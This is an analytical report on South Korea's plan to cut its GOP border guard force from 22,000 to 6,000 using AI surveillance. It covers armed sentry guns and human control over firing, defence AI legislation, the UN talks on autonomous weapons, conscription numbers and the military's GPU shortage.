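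The equipment cannot have come from the main upgrade, which had no supplier in April and still had none in November. Kim may have meant pilot equipment or a smaller purchase, or he may have described a plan as if it were already under way. The Army still kept AI at the centre of its case. 박 (2026) reported in *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* that the Army's October plan applies to the coast as well as the GOP line.

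The speed Kim describes as "instantly" is easy to achieve, because a classifier can sort a picture in a fraction of a second. Telling friend from enemy is much harder. Software could probably learn to distinguish North Korean uniforms from South Korean ones in daylight and at close range, but at night a thermal camera shows a warm figure whichever uniform the person is wearing.

Distance makes this worse. According to a US Army rule of thumb from the 1950s, an observer needs about four times as much detail to recognise what kind of target it is as to notice it, and more than six times as much to identify it. The man who fills four pixels of a thermal image at 500 metres is easy enough to notice, hard to tell from a deer and impossible to identify by his uniform. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021. Newer software may get more out of a poor image than an operator can, particularly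 by using movement over many frames, but it can't recover details the camera didn't record, such as a badge.

Uniforms don't reliably show which side a person is on. In January 1968, North Korean commandos wore South Korean uniforms. Most people who cross today are defectors, who are neither friendly nor enemy forces. In January 2022, a classifier would have correctly labelled the man inside the DMZ as a person, but the battalion commander could still have taken him for a defector coming south. Reliable tracking across cameras would have helped the commander more, because it would have shown which way the man was walking.

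The Army could make Kim's claim true in a narrower sense by giving every patrol a radio beacon. The software could then mark the people at those positions as friendly and stop raising alerts about them. Everyone else would be unknown, including infiltrators, defectors, and South Korean soldiers whose beacons had failed. Kim also said that the new system would include robots able to strike, and their operators will need to tell these people apart.

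## Armed sentry machines and who decides to fire, 2006 to 2026

South Korea's government began funding an armed sentry machine in 2003, before it had sensors on the border fence. By 2006, Samsung Techwin (an arms maker now called Hanwha Aerospace) and Korea University had built prototypes of the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount that could watch for intruders and challenge them.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a sentry machine with three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that could pick out a target two miles away by day and one mile away at night. Its gun, a Daewoo K3 light machine gun, reached only 800 metres, so someone walking straight at it in the dark at 1.5 metres per second would be in view for about nine minutes before coming into range.

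Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-1 to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the robot then tried to identify the person through voice recognition and an access code. Unlike a South Korean patrol, a defector could not know the code, so his safety depended on a spoken warning and on software that recognised surrender when someone dropped a weapon and raised their hands. Raised hands are hard to recognise at night because, at 500 metres, a forearm can be narrower than one pixel of a thermal image. A zoom lens would help if the camera were already pointing at the right person.

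Buyers could also choose less deadly weapons than a machine gun with live rounds. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* mentions rubber bullets and an acoustic device whose tone was supposed to make intruders nauseous enough to drop to the ground.

*South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (The Register, March 2007) predicted that the guns would be in place later that year, but the reported trial in the DMZ did not take place until 2010. The government classified the project, so the number of guns is not public. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* gives a price of around $200,000 each. At that price, one gun every 800 metres along the whole border would have cost a little over $60 million, well below the Army's first budget for fence sensors. Hills and bends would have required more guns, but price alone hardly explains why the guns never replaced the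 guards.

### Three degrees of human control

Military writers classify armed machines by what the operator does. With a "human in the loop", the machine may find a target and aim at it, but a person must approve the shot. With a "human on the loop", the machine selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a "human out of the loop", nobody takes part once the weapon is switched on.

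The distinction matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is asleep, on the phone to battalion or unsure what he is looking at.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves the shot | The weapon does not fire | Remote-controlled weapon station |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can stop the weapon | The weapon fires | SGR-A1, as its critics understood it |
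| Human out of the loop | Nothing after switching it on | The weapon fires | Landmine |

The DMZ has for decades had landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them without a human deciding to fire. A gun with cameras could be more selective than a mine, but it also has a much longer range.

A stop button gives limited protection. Velez-Green describes two kinds, a signal from a remote control post and a switch on the machine itself, and concedes that neither is likely to save the first person the gun wrongly shoots at. A light machine gun fires more than ten rounds a second, so it would fire about twenty rounds before an operator who took two seconds to react could stop it.

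### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

Samsung denied that the robots could fire without a person. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". News agencies reporting on that year's trial, citing a military official, also described an operator giving the order to fire.

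Velez-Green, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, collected evidence suggesting that the Samsung robot could decide to fire on its own. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, had told an engineering institute in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green inferred from this that the robot was capable of making the decision. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office also described an autonomous function, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets.

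Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer could have said the same thing to explain why he had built the gun to wait for a person. The number of news reports adds little if they relied on one another. The Navy report is stronger evidence, though it came from outside the project. Velez-Green himself concluded that nobody could be sure.

Samsung's denials are also open to doubt, because the company had reason to make them whether or not they were true. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons, said the South Koreans "got a lot of bad press" over killer robots on their border. Samsung's sales literature is somewhat better evidence because the company wrote it for customers, who would have wanted to know about an automatic mode. IFSEC Global quotes the literature as offering a "remote controlled system".

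Together, the documents support Samsung's account that a person gave the order to fire when soldiers used the gun. They do not show whether the gun also had a mode for firing without an operator. It could already find and track a target, so unless a physical lock prevented it, such a mode would have needed little more than a software change.

DoDAAM's Super aEgis 2, a later South Korean gun, can detect people up to three kilometres away. StrategyPage (2020) reported that the company and the South Korean military had tested it extensively in autonomous mode. The gun has many safety features against accidental firing, but DoDAAM can alter most of them at a customer's request so that the software detects a person and then fires. StrategyPage could not establish whether one had ever shot anybody that way. The degree of human control is therefore a setting that an army could change overnight,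 and an inspector would learn little about it from the hardware.

### Remote-controlled weapon stations

The military's current plans use the more modest term "remote-controlled weapon station". It has a machine gun or grenade launcher on a powered mount, along with a day camera, a thermal camera and usually a laser that measures distance. A cable or radio link carries the picture to an operator, who turns the weapon with a joystick.

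A heavy machine-gun bullet takes about a second and a half to travel a kilometre. In that time it drops several metres and a man walking across its path moves about two metres, so a computer corrects the aim by raising the barrel and pointing it ahead of him. Many stations can also lock on to a moving target and follow it, so the operator decides only whether to select the target and whether to fire.

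The operator has some advantages over a soldier in a trench. Nobody is shooting at him, so he can wait, and his commander can look at the same picture. But he sees the ground only through the camera, and he can't hear a man shouting that he wants to surrender unless the station has a microphone. If someone cuts the link, a gun that needs his command can't fire. That risk is one of the better military arguments for letting a gun fire by itself, and also a reason to bury the cable and keep a reaction team nearby.

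The remote-controlled stations planned for a rebuilt guard post have 12.7mm machine guns and 40mm grenade launchers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. The article says the post responds with these weapons when it detects enemy movement, but does not explain who gives the order. A remote-controlled station by definition needs a person to fire it, and nothing published about the border stations suggests that they fire without one. Even the usual warning shots take judgement, since they have to pass close enough to be noticed without hitting anyone.

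Army Chief of Staff Kim Kyuha promised "strike robot assets" in April 2026, but in his remarks in Asia Economy he did not explain what they are or who would fire them. The ministry's 2022 plan for combat systems that "recognise and judge" also leaves unclear who would decide to fire, because a machine could judge that a figure is hostile and then either shoot or wait for an operator.

### How much time the operator has

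Velez-Green argued that the border would be safer with a human on the loop, meaning that an operator supervises the guns and can intervene, but the guns can fire without waiting for approval. Operators struggle to control several guns at once, so waves of attackers or simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm them. A sniper could escape while an operator waits for approval. Seoul is only 35 miles from the border, and thinly spread defenders would have to hold until reinforcements came. He concluded that such guns would increase an attacker's losses and so make war less likely. He was responding to campaigners who feared that armed robots would make war easier to start.

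The argument is plausible for an invasion but weak for the crossings that actually happen. In January 2022, thermal equipment detected the man inside the DMZ an hour and a half before he crossed the MDL. An operator would have had time to call his commander, replay the video and send a team. In the well-documented cases, guards lost crossers because they missed or misread an alert, never because a person took a few seconds too long to approve a shot.

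An army could keep a human in the loop in peacetime and switch to automatic fire if war broke out. That would meet most of Velez-Green's concern, but someone would then have to decide when to switch, probably at night, amid confusion and alarms along a wide stretch of fence. Switching too early might start the war that person feared. North Korean soldiers sometimes work very close to the MDL, and a heavy machine gun has an effective range of nearly two kilometres, so a gun at a guard post inside the DMZ could hit them on their own side. Velez-Green wanted defensive robots to have a short range for this reason. The SGR-A1's 800-metre range would have fallen well short of the MDL from the GOP fence.

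### What an alert does to the decision

Even when a human makes the decision to fire, the software influences it. An operator who finds a shape on the screen himself starts by asking what it is, but if the software has already drawn a box around it and labelled it "enemy", he is more likely to look for reasons to agree. Psychologists call this automation bias. It grows when the software is usually right, so a better classifier can make the operator less careful about the remaining mistakes.

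An "enemy" label would often be wrong even if the classifier were very good. Suppose that of every 1,000 people the cameras pick up inside the DMZ, 995 are South Korean soldiers and work crews and five have come from the North. If the software classifies 99% of each group correctly, it will label about ten of the 995 and nearly all of the five as enemies. About two out of three "enemy" labels would then be on South Koreans. These numbers are invented, but South Korean patrols certainly outnumber intruders. Radio beacons and a list of the night's patrols would catch most of these errors, as long as the beacons worked and the patrols kept to the list.

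A correct label doesn't justify shooting either, because most people who cross are defectors. Velez-Green defended the SGR-A1's presumption that everyone was an enemy by arguing that the DMZ contained no civilians and that most refugees went round it. But people live in Daeseong-dong, inside the DMZ, and the gun would detect the defectors who do cross. The soldier who knocked on a barracks door in 2012 had just climbed the South's fence at night, and a gun that fired on suspicion might have killed him.

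Having a person decide whether to fire doesn't guarantee restraint. In September 2013, South Korean soldiers shot dead a man who was trying to cross the Imjin River into the North and had ignored their calls to come back. But a human guard can consider facts that nobody programmed into a machine, and a court can question the guard afterwards.

Guards on this border have usually erred by reacting too little. If AI removes nearly all the false alarms, they could become too ready to fire. An alert might then come once a week or less, with a clear label and a gun already pointing at the target, and the conscript on duty would have little experience of the system being wrong. The Army could measure this risk by locking the guns, showing operators staged alerts that include friendly patrols and surrendering defectors, and counting how often they chose to fire. Operators who approved nearly every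 alert within two seconds would have only nominal control over the decision to fire.

Critics in the US Congress also fear that soldiers will rely too heavily on AI and lose existing combat skills (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, expects that people will not be able to take part in every decision military AI makes. In a September 2026 ZDNet Korea report, he called for a way to stop and check it, and for systems whose actions investigators can trace. On the GOP line, tracing would require a log of what the operator saw, how the AI labelled it and when the operator fired. The log would also need accurate clocks, which the line has not always had.

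### The law at home

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). It excludes defence, so it does not apply to the sentry guns. The laws of war still apply in an armed conflict and forbid attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, but they contain no specific rule on whether software may choose the target.

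A separate bill, the Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence, would fill part of the gap. Yu Yong-weon of the opposition People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the ruling Democratic Party submitted it with 31 other lawmakers on 27 January 2026. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) describes the bill's aims as a national strategy for defence AI and a legal basis for using it safely and responsibly. Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026) lists provisions for a committee to decide policy, a policy centre, a research institute, and a basic plan that the government would have to draw up every three years.

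These are mostly institutions. Boo said the bill offered a framework "rather than focusing on regulation" and kept principles and accountability to a minimum. Neither the sponsors' statement of reasons, which the law firm 법무법인 세종 (2026) summarises, nor Lokmat Times' list covers who may fire a weapon. The articles could still include a rule on human judgement, or one could come later in the basic plan. But from what the sponsors have emphasised, the bill looks more likely to create a body that could write such a rule than to contain one.

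On 7 October 2026 the defence ministry told the National Assembly's defence committee that it aimed to see the bill enacted within the year, according to Financial News (2026). The bill seems not to have had a final vote by early December. The ministry's report also covered an amendment giving soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders, a response to the martial law declaration of December 2024. A soldier ordered to fire a sentry gun could use that right. If the gun fires by itself, the right belongs to whoever is ordered to switch it on, and that person may not know whom it will shoot.

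US policy is more explicit, as 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, explains. The Pentagon requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. Operators must understand what the system can and cannot do, see its current state, and be able to switch functions on and off. But the policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so a system with a human on the loop can satisfy it. If South Korea copied the American wording, it would get useful rules on training and displays, but the question about the SGR-A1 would remain open.

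### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. South Korea has generally preferred to build on the existing laws of war rather than ban a whole class of weapon. In 2023 it joined the United States, Japan and other allies in proposing draft articles to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with those laws. The draft did not require a person to approve each attack. It would not have restricted remote-controlled stations, and it would have allowed a gun with a human on the loop if its user could keep its effects within the law.

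Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported on 22 October that phrases on human control and protection had disappeared from the UN draft on autonomous weapons after three years of negotiation, and warned that weaker wording could lead to disaster. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. South Korea's current position on a binding treaty is unclear.

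On this timetable, the first GOP security groups will probably have been at work for a year before the experts finish. Until then, the choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop depends on the South Korean military and whatever the Assembly adds to the defence AI bill. The eventual wording will matter more at the border than in most places. Requiring a person to approve each attack would rule out automatic fire even during an invasion, while a general requirement for human judgement would let the Army decide how much judgement a fixed gun needs in a strip of land where it expects few civilians.

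## The 2026 plan to cut the guard force from 22,000 to 6,000

The Army is planning for fewer guards because South Korea has fewer young men each year. The number of 20-year-old men available for service fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022 (송, 2026, *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*). The defence ministry projects 228,000 for 2035 and 120,000 for 2043.

The number of men turning 20 falls by about 11% between 2022 and 2035, then nearly halves over the next eight years. The 2043 figure is fairly reliable because the men who will turn 20 that year were born in 2023. Ahn Gyu-back, defence minister until September 2026, put the number of births in 2023 at 118,000, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. He must have meant boys, since the country had about 230,000 births that year.

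The military can't enlist all of these men, because some fail the medical examination and others do alternative service or become officers. Ahn expected the number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to about 160,000. The second figure is probably the number serving at any one time. It can't be a yearly intake, because there are only 118,000 boys to draw from each year. If nine in ten of them served for 18 months, the military would have about 159,000 conscripts.

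Two wider counts also appear in the debate, and they are easy to confuse because the figure 560,000 occurs in both.

| Count | Who is in it | Recent figures | Projection or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available men | Men aged 20 in a given year | 332,000 (2019), 257,000 (2022) | 228,000 (2035), 120,000 (2043) |
| Conscripts | Men doing compulsory service | 220,000 (2025) | About 160,000 |
| Active troops | Conscripts, sergeants and officers | 560,000 (2019), 450,000 (2025) | About 350,000 (2040) |
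| Total defence personnel | Active troops, civilian staff and standing reservists, who serve part of each year | About 560,000 (2026) | About 500,000 (2040) |

Low birth rates explain only part of the fall in active troops since 2019. The government also shortened Army service from 21 months to 18 between 2018 and 2021, which by itself reduces the number of conscripts serving at any one time by a seventh. In *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, a newspaper column critical of the guard cuts, Koo (2026) blames earlier governments for shortening service too far to please voters.

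At the end of 2023 the ministry still planned to keep 500,000 active troops. Yang's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* reports that the National Assembly Budget Office expected this to become difficult from 2025 and predicted 350,000 to 365,000 troops by 2040 under the existing conscription system. At a press conference in September 2025, Ahn announced a plan for 350,000 combat troops by 2040, the low end of that forecast, with contractors taking over other work (The Asia Business Daily, *Ahn Gyu-baek*).

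### The briefing of 7 April 2026

At a press dinner in Seoul on 7 April 2026, Ahn said that about 22,000 soldiers were guarding the GOP line and that about 6,000 would be enough with an AI-based system. Two days later he wrote on Facebook that the ministry would make the cuts in phases, with a target date of 2040, according to TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*. The reduction would be nearly three-quarters, though TASS called it two-thirds.

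The military would review how well the new arrangement works at each stage before starting the next, according to 송. Published accounts don't give the number of guards who would remain in 2030 or 2035, or the result that would stop the cuts. Without such a threshold, the military could easily approve cuts because the shortage of soldiers had already made them unavoidable.

The 16,000 soldiers who leave the fence are to move to the rear as reaction forces. Today the Army spreads soldiers along the whole line so that someone is always fairly near. Under the plan, it would use AI to look for signs of an intruder and send mobile troops to the location. This could be a better use of soldiers, since most of those on the fence on any given night are far from any intruder. But it depends on alerts that are early and correct enough to send the troops to the right place in time.

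Moving 16,000 soldiers back from the fence frees them from sentry duty to train and do other work, but it doesn't reduce the number of soldiers the Army needs. Even abolishing all 16,000 posts would offset less than a sixth of the roughly 100,000 active troops the Army expects to lose. Ahn told a newspaper in April that lining the fence with hundreds of thousands of troops was "physically impossible", Stars and Stripes reported. But the guard force is about 5% of the active military, so the border is a small, though very visible, part of the manpower problem.

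### From 88 guards per kilometre to 24

The GOP line is 250 kilometres long, so cutting the force from 22,000 to 6,000 would reduce it from 88 guards per kilometre to 24. With three equal shifts, the number on duty at any time would fall from about 29 per kilometre to 8. If all those on duty stood at the fence, the distance between neighbours would grow from about 34 metres to 125.

Only some of the 6,000 would be at the fence at any time. At the planned density, a company holding three kilometres would have 72 people, or 24 per shift, and about 20 after subtracting 15% for leave, illness and training. If four people watch screens, two run the command post and ten form the reaction team, four are left for patrols, gates and repairs. The same calculation for today's force gives about 75 people on duty, enough to search a gully and keep watching the rest of the sector.

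The average also doesn't show differences along the line. A kilometre of steep mountain in the east may need more guards than a kilometre of open ground in the west, because cameras can't see all of the terrain and vehicles take longer to arrive. The line needs more guards at night than during the day, so the Army wouldn't use three equal shifts. The calculation also leaves out the reaction forces in the rear, which could make up for much of the lower density if they are close and alert.

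The distance between response teams determines how far an intruder can get before one arrives. A team in the middle of a three-kilometre sector has at most 1.5 kilometres to drive, which takes four and a half minutes at 20 kilometres per hour. In that time, an intruder walking one metre per second gets 270 metres from the fence. If one team covered 12 kilometres instead, the longest drive would take 18 minutes, and the intruder would get more than a kilometre away, making the area to search 16 times as large. Good cameras south of the fence could track him in the meantime, but surveillance often failed there in past breaches.

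The Army would also need reserves for bad weather and breakdowns. If rain again knocked out 15.9 kilometres of sensor fence, as it did in August 2020, the Army would need about 1,000 extra soldiers, a sixth of the future guard force, to guard that stretch as densely as it does today. Some could come from the reaction forces if they had been trained on the GOP line and the storm had not also washed out the roads.

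The planned force would be very sensitive to false alarms. If soldiers had to check one alarm in 20 on foot and each trip took half an hour, the 320 alarms a day that the Joint Chiefs found at a company outpost in 2020 would require 16 trips, or eight hours of a reaction team's time. A company with 75 people on duty could send a second team, but one with 20 would have to take people off the screens to do so. The AI equipment therefore has to work before the guards leave, and that requirement remains unmet after the bidders' failures in the 2025 and 2026 trials.

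### The June outline for the armed forces of 2040

The guard cut is part of a much larger reorganisation, which the ministry outlined at a seminar in Seoul on 9 June 2026. According to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 군 간부 비율 63%·단기 장교 복무기간 단축 추진* (2026), the reorganisation would reduce total defence personnel to 500,000 by 2040. The article gives the current total as 580,000, while the ministry's figure in August was 560,000. Conscripts would fall from 60% to 37% of active troops, and officers and sergeants would make up the rest.

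Front-line divisions would stay at least 90% active-duty, while battalions in divisions that the Army brings to full strength only in wartime would consist entirely of reservists. Some corps would merge. The outline also included corps-level guard brigades, which the Army took up in its October announcement.

The active force would shrink from 450,000 troops today to 350,000 in 2040. The number of conscripts would fall from 270,000 to about 130,000, while the number of officers and sergeants would have to rise from 180,000 to about 220,000. The plan therefore needs some 40,000 more career soldiers from a much smaller generation. The figure of 270,000 conscripts is based on the ministry's 60% share, which doesn't match Ahn's count of 220,000, though his count may cover the Army alone.

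*ROTC 임관 충족률 78%, 부사관은 계획의 절반… 초급간부 '양성 절벽'* (오, 2026) reports that reserve officer cadets, who train at university, filled only 78% of this year's target for new Army officers. The rate has fallen four years in a row, even though the Army lowered the target by about 500. For three years, the military has recruited around half as many new sergeants as it planned.

The ministry plans to respond with better pay and a new route into the career. It wants newly appointed sergeants to earn about 40 million won (some 27,000 US dollars) a year by 2029, and senior sergeants would get 60 to 70 million. Under "selective enlistment", a young man could choose between short service as a conscript and longer service as a technical sergeant. Ahn wanted about 50,000 such specialists, who could later take their skills to industry. That would cover the shortfall of 40,000 if enough men chose the longer service,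 but the prospect of industry jobs would also give them a reason to leave the Army.

*What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes a version of the scheme that would cut a conscript's service from 18 months to 10. If nine in ten of the 120,000 men available in 2043 served for ten months, the military would have about 90,000 conscripts at any one time, even if nobody chose to become a sergeant instead. That is fewer than the roughly 130,000 in the outline for 2040. The Assembly would probably also have to amend the Military Service Act, which lets the government take no more than six months off the statutory two years.

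Ten-month service would make experience on the fence even scarcer. After training, a conscript might spend seven or eight months on the GOP line and never see the same stretch in both summer and winter. This is a good reason to staff the control rooms with sergeants who stay for years. A guard force of 6,000 is small enough for the Army to fill mostly with professionals, if it can recruit them and doesn't need them more urgently elsewhere.

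Automation also creates work, because drones and cameras need operators, technicians and data analysts. 송 noted in September that South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024. The ministry hasn't made clear whether the 6,000 includes the people who repair the cameras. If it doesn't, the real reduction is smaller than 16,000.

### Still without approval

The 2040 plan does not appear to have final approval. Ahn had hoped for the president's signature in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. On 5 August he reported the plan to President Lee Jae Myung and said he would ask for approval after the Defence Reform Committee considered it. According to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026), the ministry divided the cuts into three five-year phases, the first ending in 2030. An official said earlier reforms had cut troops too abruptly,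 so this one would adjust the numbers year by year, and promised detailed figures once the president approved the plan.

WikiTree (2026), a Seoul news site, reported on 5 October that the plan still had to go through the ministry's internal procedures, the committee and the president. It reported a cut of 130,000 from 480,000 active troops, while NewsTomato reported a cut of about 100,000 from about 450,000. Either cut would leave roughly 350,000. WikiTree's higher starting figure may include authorised posts that are empty.

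Kang Shin-chul, a retired Army general, replaced Ahn as defence minister on 22 September, as 오 reported. President Lee backed the shift to a career-led force in his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October, according to iNews24 (2026), so the direction probably won't change. But Kang could choose a different number, since the figure of 6,000 came from Ahn and is part of a plan that nobody has signed.

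Some people also oppose the reform for reasons that have little to do with the border. *Impeachment petition against defense minister tops 75,000 as reform backlash mounts* (Bahk, 2026) reported that an online petition to impeach Ahn had gathered more than 75,000 signatures by late June, mainly because of his plan to merge the military academies. Combining the reforms in one package lets the ministry match units to people and equipment, but it also exposes the guard plan to delays from disputes over the academy merger.

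### Handing the coast to the Coast Guard

The Army guards beaches as well as the land border, and the ministry wants to transfer the coastal task to the Coast Guard, a civilian maritime police force. This would relieve the 22nd Infantry Division of 70 kilometres of coast, leaving it 30 kilometres of land front to watch. The ministry is considering the transfer for the 2030s or later, so the Army will still need coastal guards and equipment for years. In June, Ahn still included the coast and riverbanks in the surveillance he wanted to move to AI, according to *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm* (Jeon, 2026).

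Kim Yong-tae, an opposition lawmaker, objected in October that the Coast Guard isn't ready to take over coastal guard duty. *해경 경비함정 189척, 지뢰·기뢰 탐지 장비 ‘0대’…해안경계 이관 앞두고 안전 공백 우려* (이, 2026) reported that none of the Coast Guard's 189 patrol vessels can detect sea mines or landmines that have washed out of the North. The 2027 budget proposal has no money for detection equipment. Before any transfer, Kim wants the Coast Guard to have the equipment, trained people and clear powers, and wants a check that it can work securely with the Army's systems.

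Under an existing agreement, the military deals with mines and shells wherever they are found, and the Coast Guard keeps boats away until the bomb disposal team arrives. That arrangement could continue after a transfer. Between 2021 and 2026, the Coast Guard received only 24 reports of suspicious objects and handed ten of them to the military or other agencies as dangerous. A drifting mine can sink a fishing boat no matter which agency is responsible for it, but the lack of mine detectors is a weak reason to reject the transfer.

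Intruders who reach land pose a more serious difficulty, because patrol boats cannot pursue them there. The man who swam ashore in February 2021 passed coastal cameras and then walked inland. The Coast Guard would need people to watch those cameras and armed teams to go after anyone who appears on them, or it would have to call the Army, which would take time. If it has to hire several thousand people for this, the manpower problem will have moved from the Army to the Coast Guard, although a civilian force can recruit women and older people more freely than a conscript army can.

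### Civilian guards

Ahn also wanted private companies to guard more of the bases in the rear. In June the ministry was considering a law that would let certified companies work for the military, according to Metro (2026), a Seoul newspaper. The draft covers supply, building management and technical training, and may extend to guarding rear bases. Nothing in the article suggests that contractors would patrol the GOP fence, so they would help the border only indirectly, by freeing soldiers who now work at gates and warehouses elsewhere.

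Supporters say this would let soldiers concentrate on combat and would give work to middle-aged people with military experience. Sung Il-jong of the opposition People Power Party, a former chair of the Assembly's defence committee, welcomed the ministry's move. He had earlier proposed using people in their forties to sixties as rear guards.

Critics ask who would be allowed to carry a gun. A guard without one can lock a gate and raise the alarm but can't stop an armed intruder, and South Koreans haven't agreed on how far to arm company employees. Critics also doubt that contractors would fit into the chain of command in an emergency. As civilians, they would come under labour law and might strike.

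The ministry has not yet resolved these problems, but it has promised to consult experts before it settles the details. The strike problem looks the easiest to solve, because South Korean law already forbids some workers at arms manufacturers from striking. Command is a harder problem, because an officer can order a conscript to stay at his post under fire and a military court can punish him for leaving it, while a contractor's employee can resign. This may be acceptable in peacetime at a supply depot far from the front, but the South would have to expect commando raids on rear bases at the start of a war.

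### The fear of a security gap

Koo agreed that the military should expand AI surveillance and that the low birth rate might leave it little choice. He objected to cutting the guard force before anyone had shown that the system works. His main example was Israel, which in 2023 relied on a sensor-equipped fence around Gaza and had moved many of its troops to the West Bank. Hamas broke through on 7 October and killed more than 1,000 people. Koo quoted Joo Eun-sik, who heads a security institute, as saying that AI "cannot fully replace humans". He added that North Korea is far stronger than Hamas and has been fortifying its own side of the MDL.

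Ahn answered that the cuts would be gradual. "There is no need to fear that troop numbers will be reduced tomorrow," he wrote in April, and he called the change "a necessity, not a choice".

Cutting the guard force gradually reduces the risk, because the Army can stop before 2040 if the equipment performs poorly, but it doesn't show that 6,000 guards will be enough. The troop shortage is also a weaker justification than it seems. Active troops would fall by about 22% between now and 2040, while the guard force would fall by 73%. If the guard force shrank only as fast as the rest of the military, about 17,000 guards would remain. The shortage forces the ministry to cut something, but the ministry chose to make the deepest cut at the fence. There may be good reasons for that choice, since a camera can replace a sentry more easily than an infantryman in an attack, but the ministry has to argue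 for it.

The comparison with Israel is useful up to a point. Israel's defence around Gaza failed partly because Hamas used drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns, which disrupted the warning, and partly because the nearest strong forces were too far away. Both could happen in Korea. Keeping all 22,000 GOP guards would not stop a North Korean invasion, because their task is to give warning. The number of guards at the border fence therefore matters less than where the 16,000 withdrawn guards are stationed and how they would learn of an attack after the cameras were lost.

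Koo wanted better thermal devices and cameras on the GOP fence, and roads that would let troops from the second line reach it in an emergency. These proposals are compatible with Ahn's plan, but Koo would make the improvements before cutting troops, whereas Ahn announced the size of the cut before any supplier had passed the tests. Koo also suspected that the government was reducing front-line troops to please the North. The demographic figures are enough to explain the cut without that motive, though they can't rule it out.

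Past experience supports Koo's caution. The ministry also promised that the first electronic system would save troops, but the guard units hardly shrank. AI could save more if it takes over most of the watching. Given that record, though, the ministry should expect to have to prove this on one sector first.

### Five hundred processors for a need of 50,000

The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* (28 April 2026) raised another doubt, about whether the military had enough graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do many calculations at once, and modern AI runs on them. The military estimated that it needed about 50,000 to carry out its AI plans immediately. According to the article it had about 500, although the holdings it lists add up to 571.

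| Where | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Agency for Defense Development, which researches weapons | 480 |
| Computer rooms of the armed services | 55 |
| Defense Integrated Data Center | 32 |
| Battlefield data centre for wartime communications | 4 |

Buying more would not solve the problem, because the military has nowhere to put them. The weapons agency gave up a plan to buy another 320 in 2025 for lack of space. The defence data centre in Yongin can hold 249 and the one in Gyeryong 480, limits set by power and cooling as well as floor space. The intelligence service's security rules prohibit the military from using commercial clouds such as Naver's. A new military data centre would have to be underground and protected against chemical weapons and electromagnetic pulses, and the military expects it to cost more than 2 trillion won.

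A military official replied that the ministry was pursuing additional data centres. The ministry has also begun to open five defence AI hubs where soldiers, universities and companies can work together. The first opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 12 October and concentrates on robots, according to Jhoo (2026), *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. A later hub in southern Seoul will work on automatic target recognition for the Air Force, the closest of the five to what border cameras need. The hubs are research sites, and their published descriptions don't include the number of processors.

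The Asia Business Daily presented the shortage as a reason to doubt the cut of 16,000 guards. But the 50,000 covers military AI in general, and the article doesn't give the border's share, which is probably very small. A program that finds people in camera images is small by today's standards. It can run on a cheap processor beside the camera, or one data-centre GPU can handle the video from dozens of cameras. If the border had 1,000 cameras and each GPU served 30, it would need about 34 GPUs. The military already has many times that number, although other projects presumably use them.

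Training the software takes more computing power than running it, but a few dozen GPUs for some weeks should be enough for a detector of this type. Large language models and command systems that combine data from the whole military need far more, and an estimate in the tens of thousands of GPUs is more likely to be based on them. The system that will suggest responses to GOP commanders may need some of that capacity. A lack of labelled pictures from the border, or the rules on who may see them, might stop a camera from telling a man from a deer, but a lack of processors would not.

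Small processors at the fence have to survive summer heat and winter nights well below freezing, and soldiers have to update the software on all of them without leaving a way in for hackers. Both are maintenance problems, an area where the first electronic system did badly.

### What the budgets provide

The government's 2027 defence budget proposal is 73.28 trillion won, 8.2% more than in 2026, according to Financial News. It includes 22.71 trillion won for new weapons and equipment, up 13.8%, with drones and anti-drone defences among the priorities. The totals don't list border spending separately, and there seems to be no public figure for all border surveillance in either year.

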